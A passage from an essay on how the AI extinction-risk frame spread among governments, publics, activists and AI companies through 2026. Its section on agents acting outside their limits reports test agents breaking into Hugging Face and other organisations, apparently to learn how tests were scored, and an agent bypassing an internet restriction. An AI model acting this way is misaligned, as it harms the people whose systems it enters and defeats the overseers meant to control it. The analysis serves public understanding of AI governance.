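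The experts sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions and reported that some researchers thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. Their "systemic risks" included lost jobs, environmental damage and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. The AI Act uses the same term for a quite different list of dangers.

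The report was broad enough that a government could find support in it for almost any position except ignoring AI. The sections on loss of control and weapons were useful for the European code. In their joint foreword, the French and British ministers wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety", which made the report both an argument for safety and a promise of growth. India's priorities matched the pages on unequal access, but the New Delhi Declaration does not mention the report, even though a second edition had appeared earlier that month.

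The report probably did more to keep loss of control on the agenda than to settle any question about it. Because the experts set out their disagreements, a minister could not honestly cite them as proof that the danger was either real or imaginary. Members of what Haas calls an epistemic community share beliefs about causes, and the experts had no such shared beliefs about loss of control.

### What African governments said

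*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines how African governments present AI. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies from 13 countries and the Union.

Iluobe and Selvan divided the risks into two groups. "Proximate" risks come from systems already in use, and include election disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" risks build up as AI becomes more capable. They include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic oversight, and systems that pursue goals in conflict with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan then rated each strategy for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and institutional detail. They also sorted the speakers into three groups by posture.

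| Posture in speeches | Governments | Safety in speeches | Safety in strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development Champions | Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda | Low | Medium-high in Ethiopia, low in Zambia and Côte d'Ivoire |
| Strategic Balancers | Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda | Medium | High in Nigeria, medium-high in Ghana and Rwanda |
| Governance Advocates | South Africa, Kenya, Morocco, African Union | High in Morocco, medium-high elsewhere | High in Morocco, medium-high in Kenya and the Union, medium in South Africa |

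All 14 strategies strongly emphasized development, and six scored low on safety. When governments discussed danger, they nearly always meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or jobs. None paid much attention to structural risks. Four governments scored higher on safety in their strategies than in their speeches. In Ethiopia, for example, officials wrote about risk at some length, while the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber" worried him more than AI. Iluobe and Selvan caution that strategies often describe more than a government can carry out.

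One possible reason is that governments put off safety until they have dealt with hospitals, schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan find this explanation incomplete, because several of the harms have already occurred. Altered audio clips circulated during Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI reported attempts to use its tools to influence Ghana's presidential election. They add that disinformation has identifiable victims and fits rules that ministries already have, while a risk such as the concentration of power is hard to legislate against. They also think large technology firms have encouraged governments to put adoption first.

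The study has weaknesses. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language and give no measure of how consistently they applied their ratings. They thank people at an effective altruism conference for ideas, and they treat the neglect of structural risk as a mistake to correct. The category is also too broad to show whether the existential-risk frame reached Africa, since it covers both a machine with the wrong goals and dependence on foreign companies.

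Kenya's strategy warns of "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. Kenyan officials were evidently worried about losing control of their country's future to foreign corporations rather than to machines. A campaigner trying to reach them would find it much easier to start from that worry, which would be frame bridging or extension in Snow's terms, than to convince them that they had overlooked the real danger.

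### Foreign to local concerns, or nothing to gain?

One explanation for this pattern is that the frame did not match what people in poorer countries worried about. This is consistent with most of the African documents, Modi's argument, and Benford and Snow's findings about frames that clash with daily experience. Another explanation is that governments without frontier developers had little to gain from adopting the frame. They could not stop a dangerous model through regulation because the companies that might build one were based elsewhere, and a global slowdown might leave their countries permanently behind.

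The effect of pressing development needs is hard to separate from the effect of having no frontier laboratories, because the countries with the most pressing needs are mostly the ones without laboratories. Morocco has both characteristics, yet its government emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other in Africa, in policy documents as well as speeches. Kenya was the only African country to join the international network of safety institutes.

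Europe doesn't fit the simple form of the second explanation. Apart from Mistral, the EU has hardly any companies near the frontier, yet it passed the strictest law. It had something to gain from doing so because American companies want to sell to 450 million Europeans. If Kenya passed the same law, a company that disliked it could leave. The size of a country's market may therefore matter more than whether it has an AI laboratory.

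Having a frontier developer did not reliably make a government keener on the frame either. France resisted binding rules partly because it wanted to protect Mistral. The United States had the leading laboratories and the largest network of advocates throughout these years, but it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under Biden and refused to sign the Paris statement under Trump. American companies and culture can't explain that change, because they changed far less than the government did.

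The lists of signatories suggest that the host also mattered a great deal. Of the 28 countries that had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not contain the word "risk". So many governments are unlikely to have changed their minds about the danger in 27 months. Most were probably willing to sign whatever non-binding text the host had drafted, which makes their signatures at Bletchley weaker evidence of belief than they seemed in 2023.

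## Attempts to win a mass constituency, 2023 to 2026

Most people who agreed with the existential-risk frame did nothing about it. In a September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans said that AI could destroy humanity one day. In February of that year, PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, had held its biggest protest so far, in London, and about 300 people came.

### Agreeing and acting

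How many people agree depends on the question. The 63% figure, from a Politico poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an earlier YouGov survey in which 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Britons to name the three most likely causes of human extinction without suggesting any, and few mentioned AI. The table also includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and a 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

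| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, July 2023, 1,001 voters | Do you agree with the 2023 extinction statement? | 70% agreed |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years? | Climate change 58%, nuclear and similar weapons 42%, pandemics 37%, AI 9% |
| YouGov, US, October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
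| Politico, US, September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI could wipe out human society? | 63% from moderate to certain |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US, September 2026, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |

Like AI researchers, the public agreed that AI was a danger when pollsters raised it but seldom thought of it unprompted. In the 2025 YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so a person could fear the technology and still use it.

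The Dutch sociologist Bert Klandermans distinguished consensus mobilization, which is winning people's agreement, from action mobilization, which is getting them to act. In 1983 he and Dirk Oegema surveyed a Dutch community before a demonstration in The Hague against American cruise missiles. About three-quarters of residents sympathised with the cause. About 60% sympathised and had also come across an appeal to take part, 10% meant to go, and 4% went.

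Even so, around half a million people marched in The Hague. Churches, unions and political parties had relayed the invitation to their members, and the Dutch government could refuse to take the missiles. Most people who feared AI in 2026 belonged to no organization that would ask them to march, and the companies they feared were often abroad. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities already want more careful development but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. That is part of the explanation, but people who think an issue is vital may still stay home if nobody invites them or they doubt that marching would help.

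### Protest

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for an international treaty halting work on the most powerful systems. In June 2025 about 60 people held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing full safety information. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI making the same complaint. The campaign probably attracted legislators because they could condemn a specific broken promise without deciding how likely extinction was.

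StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, uses civil disobedience to campaign for a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Police arrested a handful of members who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of the group's founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office for about a month in an unsuccessful attempt to make the company stop developing advanced AI.

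Stop the AI Race, a separate protest in San Francisco in March 2026, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". Such a group has few connections to the churches, unions and parents' associations that could bring in other people. Its size may also put people off because, in Granovetter's terms, someone who will march only with 10,000 others won't join 200.

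Protest groups also lacked the steady income that a mass membership provides. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for support, asked how PauseAI would tell its volunteers that it had money only until October. The local chapters mostly supported themselves but relied on the central organization for coordination.

### Briefing lawmakers

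ControlAI, a London campaign group, briefed legislators directly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes meetings with members of both houses of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

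García Martínez found that she lacked the authority to tell a politician that AI might cause extinction, so she handed over the 2023 extinction statement, and people noticed company heads and Bill Gates among the signatories. She then explained that developers train AI on data without fully understanding how the resulting systems work, and asked for public support for regulating the most advanced ones. One in three of the lawmakers agreed to support the campaign, which explicitly described AI as an extinction risk. By the end of 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed it.

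This is an impressive result for a team of about three people, and it casts doubt on the officials' earlier belief that talk of extinction would scare politicians away. But the politicians who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. The account also comes from the campaign itself. Signing did not commit anyone to vote for a particular bill, and Parliament has not passed one.

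ControlAI also used polls to show lawmakers that their constituents cared. In its survey with YouGov, 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that AI systems were safe before releasing them. A politician could reasonably conclude that supporting such a rule would offend few people, but not that opposing it would cost her votes. *UK Compass*, a report based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, claims that opinions about AI increasingly affect how people vote, but those voters may be thinking about jobs or children rather than existential risk.

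### A bestseller and paid creators

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the book's whole argument and allows no exceptions. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and led to many interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares.

Other campaigners tried to reach people who would never read such a book. The Future of Life Institute spent millions on publicity about AI risk and offered grants to people who made online videos about it. The Frame Fellowship trained video-makers to cover the subject. Viewers may trust a creator they watch every week more than a scientist they have never heard of, so such schemes gain some of the persuasive force of personal ties. A paid creator loses that advantage if the audience learns of the payment from somebody else. Views and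 sales measure only how many people a message reached, and few of those people may have acted on it.

### Three tests of the message

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, had used a Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to seek funding for experiments on wording. The proposal described a "mobilization gap" between concern and participation. In March 2026 the group published a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act.

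Environmental damage scored highest on the index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The scores seem to be relative to the top one, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention. But that figure doesn't show which harm persuaded them, and signing a petition during a survey takes much less effort than attending a meeting.

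In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They worked for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They wrote three messages on each of six topics: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

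Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Participants had to choose a least compelling message each time, so a theme could come last even if it moved them somewhat. Each theme also had only three messages. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, and the existential-risk messages may have been poor examples. Participants did not have to act on any message, and in focus groups, people who cared about jobs seldom connected them with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at prompting people to express worry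 than at getting workers to attend a meeting.

Greg Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

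Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The share of participants who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

The event had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of a book with an alarming title, and more than half of those matched already put the risk at 40% or higher.

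| Test | What people did | What it measured | Result for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Change Lab, 3,467 Britons | Read about harms from AI | Willingness to act | 14, against 100 for environmental harm |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, 1,063 Americans | Chose between short messages | Which message they said would make them act | Last of six themes |
| Harvard, 89 attendees | Heard a talk and a discussion | Belief, confidence and priority | Mean estimate up by about six percentage points |

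These results are consistent because an hour of argument can raise belief among people who came to hear it, even if a short message about extinction does little to make a stranger act. All three tests took place before the public warnings from Anthropic staff in September 2026. A petition that opened with those warnings, Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, collected more than 29,000 signatures. Nobody tested it against a version about jobs, so we can't tell whether people signed because extinction had become a better recruiting message or because AI was in the news.

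### Why everyday frames work better

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experiments on the first and last of these explanations in the case of AI.

In a 2016 article, Pauline Ketelaars compared organisers' stated reasons for a demonstration with those of participants. Participants were more likely to share the organisers' frame when it referred to everyday experience than when it was abstract or technical. People at a march against superintelligence might therefore be there for many other reasons. But Ketelaars questioned only people who came, so her findings can't show how many more would have come for a different message.

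The Dutch demonstration of 1983 is evidence that a threat to millions of lives can bring large crowds out to protest. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was less abstract than an AI takeover, because people had seen photographs of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. The existential-risk frame may be hard to mobilize around because people cannot picture the disaster, rather than because it is so large.

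### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, over three times the number shown on the institute's page for the 2023 pause letter.

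The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, along with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden, also signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

This time the organisers proposed a single remedy, a prohibition, and listed many dangers, including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, threats to national security and extinction. The 2023 extinction statement had named only extinction and proposed no remedy. Company leaders had signed that statement, but a prohibition would have stopped their main project.

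In Snow's terms, the institute united the signatories mainly through frame bridging. A friar worried about human dignity and a nationalist worried about the power of technology companies could already oppose superintelligence, and the institute didn't ask either to adopt the other's reasons. Adding economic obsolescence to the list of dangers was also a form of frame extension.

The signatories postponed their disagreements. If scientists agreed in 2030 that a company could control a superintelligent system, and a majority of voters approved, a computer scientist who feared only loss of control might accept it. A religious signatory might still think it an affront to human dignity, and a populist might object to one company owning it. The text also doesn't specify which public has to approve, or how an inspector would recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it.

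They differed over ordinary AI and over government too. In May 2025 the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez warned Trump about machines that nobody could control, but added that they did not want to slow the AI revolution. A worldwide ban would need international enforcement, which nationalists such as Bannon usually resist.

Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, Sanders complained that a handful of the richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon could agree with that complaint but oppose most of Sanders's remedies. Their alliance may help to stop a bill that both dislike, but they would find it harder to write one together.

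### Jobs, children and data centres

Campaigners found potential supporters among people with everyday concerns about AI. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people in a British survey were worried about AI's economic effects. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers. The next year it supported California's SB 1047, although that bill was about catastrophic harm. Actors and safety campaigners both wanted legal limits on AI companies. But a union can usually win pay, notice and consent without affecting how powerful the next model is, so the two groups' interests diverge once a company agrees to bargain.

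Cases of harm to children give campaigners identifiable victims. Several American families blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero through the pause letter and the Bletchley summit, then rose with news of such a death in August 2025. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 69% of parents worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed testing advanced systems for loss of control, also introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. Campaigners can argue that a company unable to stop its chatbot from harming a teenager is unlikely to control a much more capable system. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a chatbot that keeps a lonely child talking may be doing what its maker rewarded in training.

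Opposition to data centres mobilised the most people. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against them, mainly over water, electricity prices and noise. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures ended a project. Around 60% of American voters supported limits on new data centres, with little difference between the parties, according to an Associated Press poll reported by Common Dreams.

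Data centres also matter to the existential-risk frame because companies need them to train powerful models, and they are easy to find. In December 2025 Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which would address local complaints and also slow the AI race. Blocking one project locally does not slow the race, since the company can move the project, and its noise, to the next county.

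Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues that campaigns against specific AI harms have remained too scattered to become a movement. As one example, it says the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man misidentified by facial recognition software, led activists to force cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco's ban came in 2019, before the arrest. Activists there won it without a famous victim, by asking the city council for a measure it had the power to pass.

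### Does a broader movement dilute the claim?

The case for broadening the campaign is that different harms often call for the same rules. Trippenbach and colleagues list testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection as examples. Parents might demand audits because they worry about how chatbots affect children, and the same auditors could later examine whether a model resists shutdown. Campaigners against air pollution and campaigners for wildlife similarly built up environmental law without setting out to help each other. IPPR, a British think tank, already saw an anti-AI coalition forming around extreme risks, copyright, children's safety and QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT.

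The main objection is that legislators may satisfy the new recruits with small concessions. If they set an age limit for chatbots, many parents will have what they wanted and stop campaigning, while the company trains its next model as before. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say campaigners would have to work deliberately to turn narrow victories into general rules.

Another objection concerns honesty. A person who joins to protect jobs, then learns that the organisers would gladly accept mass unemployment in exchange for a lower risk of extinction, has reason to feel used. Opponents could also call the everyday concerns a pretext, which would damage the movement's credibility on all of them. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi offer some evidence that talk of extinction does not crowd out other concerns, but they didn't test what happens when campaigners keep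 quiet about their main concern.

Alliances between separate organisations avoid part of this problem. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from laws against selling alcohol, and the Baptists did not have to change their sermons. PauseAI could likewise support a union's bill, openly giving extinction as its reason while the union gives another. This is bridging instead of extension, and it leaves each group free to oppose the other on the next bill. Some activists may not be tolerant enough for such alliances. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a PauseAI gathering, would not fully endorse even technical safety research, because success might help companies build more capable AI.

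### Violence

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. PauseAI and StopAI both publicly commit to non-violence. StopAI had enforced that commitment in November 2025 by expelling one of its founders, who it said had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. It also told the police that he might be a danger to people working at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

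Violence is especially damaging to movements whose credibility depends on their good conduct, as Benford and Snow observed of Operation Rescue. AI campaigners also face the difficulty that they tell people everyone may soon die and then ask them to sign a petition. Most people who believe the warning but doubt that a petition will help do nothing, but a few may conclude that the danger justifies violence. A campaign can reduce that risk by offering lawful action that people think might work, which it also needs to turn agreement into participation.

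## Company staff, chief executives and heads of government in 2026

No leading AI laboratory stopped training in response to the pause letter of March 2023. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all backed a call to slow down. The events of 2026 changed their public proposals more than their beliefs, since most of them had accepted the existential-risk frame years earlier. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, Musk had signed the pause letter, and Amodei and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement.

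### Agents that acted outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the online library of AI models, without being asked to. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI took about a week to establish that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists Meta among the companies that reported incidents.

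The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that people should still worry, because a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have been catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had given damage on that scale as an example of a catastrophe in its 2023 policy, though it would still be an endurable harm in Bostrom's scheme.

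The state legislators who sponsored three AI safety laws also warned only of harms short of extinction. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called the incidents a "warning shot" and said that rogue models could endanger digital infrastructure and essential systems. Advocates of the existential-risk frame went further. Nate Soares described how agents that break out of a test could lead to agents that hide their tracks, copy themselves, improve their own abilities and eventually crowd humanity out.

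Sceptics blamed carelessness by the companies. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, mentions both uncontrollable technology and negligence, and calls the difference irrelevant to its argument. The difference does affect the remedy, because fines and lawsuits should make careless companies more careful, but if careful companies can't reliably control their agents either, they need time for research that nobody has finished.

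The incidents bear on some of the frame's claims much more than on others.

| Claim | What the 2026 incidents add |
|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes act outside the limits their developers set | Direct evidence, from more than one company |
| Developers may not notice at once | Direct evidence, from OpenAI's delay |
| People could become unable to stop such a system | Weak evidence, because people did stop these ones |
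| Such a system could kill or permanently disempower everyone | Almost none, without further assumptions about its abilities and aims |

The agents' apparent motive fits Norbert Wiener's warning about badly stated purposes, and it did not require the will that Arthur Samuel said machines lack. Amodei wrote that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. This is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of a machine that tries to survive at all costs, but it is consistent with Bostrom's argument, in which a machine protects itself only as a means to its goal. An agent breaking into a company to learn about its own marks is still very different from one trying to take over the world, and the rest of the existential-risk argument still depends on forecasts about more capable systems.

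### "Pacing the Frontier"

Before the July attack, company leaders had already asked for a way to slow AI. In June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had published a similar statement the week before. The attack probably made other people more willing to listen to these proposals.

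On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", because companies could soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing such work. The page listed 1,171 names the next day, and Willison reported 1,324 soon after.

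The signatories' reasoning is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented and give each company's benefit, with A's first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

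Each company gains one point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they'd get by slowing together. Suppose inspectors can detect racing and a government takes 2 points from any company that races. If the other company slows, racing then yields 2 and slowing yields 3. If the other company races, racing yields 0 and slowing yields 1, so both slow down. The signatories wanted somebody to build the means of detection and agreement. The example assumes that each company prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race, which may be false of a company that expects to win.

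Many of the best-known signatories had accepted the existential-risk frame long before. Jan Leike, whose 2016 thesis credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with publicising it, signed as an Anthropic employee. Amodei had worked on *Concrete Problems* the same year. Meta provides better evidence of a change. Its leaders did not sign the extinction statement in 2023, but its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed in 2026 and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

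Most employees did not sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's had signed. Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, for the reasons Granovetter gave. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that each person learns that others also see a possible need to coordinate.

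This staff petition was also very different from the 2018 one against Google's Maven project, in which employees opposed their own management. Anthropic's chief executive signed this one, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials. The letter is good evidence of what company leaders were ready to say in public, but weaker evidence of independent pressure from staff.

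The letter does not mention extinction. Mowshowitz thinks its vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. In the personal comments beside the letter, one OpenAI researcher wrote that humanity must coordinate "to survive", while other signatories wrote about cyberattacks or the public interest. Soares called the text "softpedaling" and complained that it opened by saying a good future was "not guaranteed", when experts were arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was between 2% and 20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

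The bridge is a fair comparison for the size of the risk. It is a weaker one for the remedy, because a city can close its own bridge but no single government or company can shut down AI.

### Pauses, and the case for pacing

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026. OpenAI paused training on its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it built new guardrails. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training bypassed a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

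These pauses required more of the companies than a signature would have. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and each was responding to a particular failure. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, yet it suspended work later that year.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

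1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks sometimes have supervisors on the premises in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Its evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The second step would need government help, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop products. For the third step, Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to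 pace AI development*.

He insisted that pacing did not mean halting, and that a pause had made little sense in 2023. Models then could do little to deceive people or act in the world, he argued, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for research on controlling AI, which needs capable models to study. It is less convincing for inspection, treaties and legal powers, which governments could have begun to work out in 2023 without such models. The employees complained in July that the world still lacked those tools.

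| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Staff letter, July 2026 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | AI progress that outruns understanding and control | The same, with cyberattacks by swarms of agents |
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Develop the tools to slow down | Improve models more slowly, under outside inspection |
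| When | Immediately, for at least six months | When it becomes necessary | Now, with no fixed length |
| Who acts first | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | The US government | Companies |

Because the request in July was for an option, a person could support it without thinking it was time to use that option. Some people could even want pacing because they want AI to advance faster. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) defends pacing without appealing to extinction risk, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

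In late September, Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote a paper on an intelligence explosion with Hinton and Bengio, who had warned about the risks of AI earlier.

### What the other chief executives agreed to

Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the move a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories, but they agreed on less than the headlines suggested.

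Altman accepted the need to pace frontier development and made the same commitment on evaluators. He saw no need to wait for new laws or a competition-law exemption before starting. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, and linked it to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and no small group to be in control. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

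Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. That qualification leaves out most of what Amodei had asked for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so withholding them from customers would not have prevented the attack.

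The commitment on evaluators also soon narrowed slightly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December, Mowshowitz writes that the companies were letting evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, not giving them all the access an employee has. Evaluators who can't see how a company trains its models can still check the finished ones, but Amodei's first step was meant to cover training as well.

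### Stock listings and new laws

Sceptics asked what the companies stood to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company had already filed a confidential draft with US regulators. Investors can also take a warning that a company's product could take over the internet as a sign that the product is powerful, and a slowdown tends to keep the leading company ahead.

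Altman partly replied the day the essay appeared, telling Fortune that listing OpenAI's shares that year would be "ill-advised" given concerns about safety. A company using fear to raise its share price would presumably want to list while people were afraid. But OpenAI may have given up little by waiting, since its finance chief had recently told staff to expect a listing in 2027 at the earliest. Musk was not an entirely independent supporter either, because Anthropic rents a lot of computing capacity from him.

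A better reply came from Amodei's proposals for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlined a federal law on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
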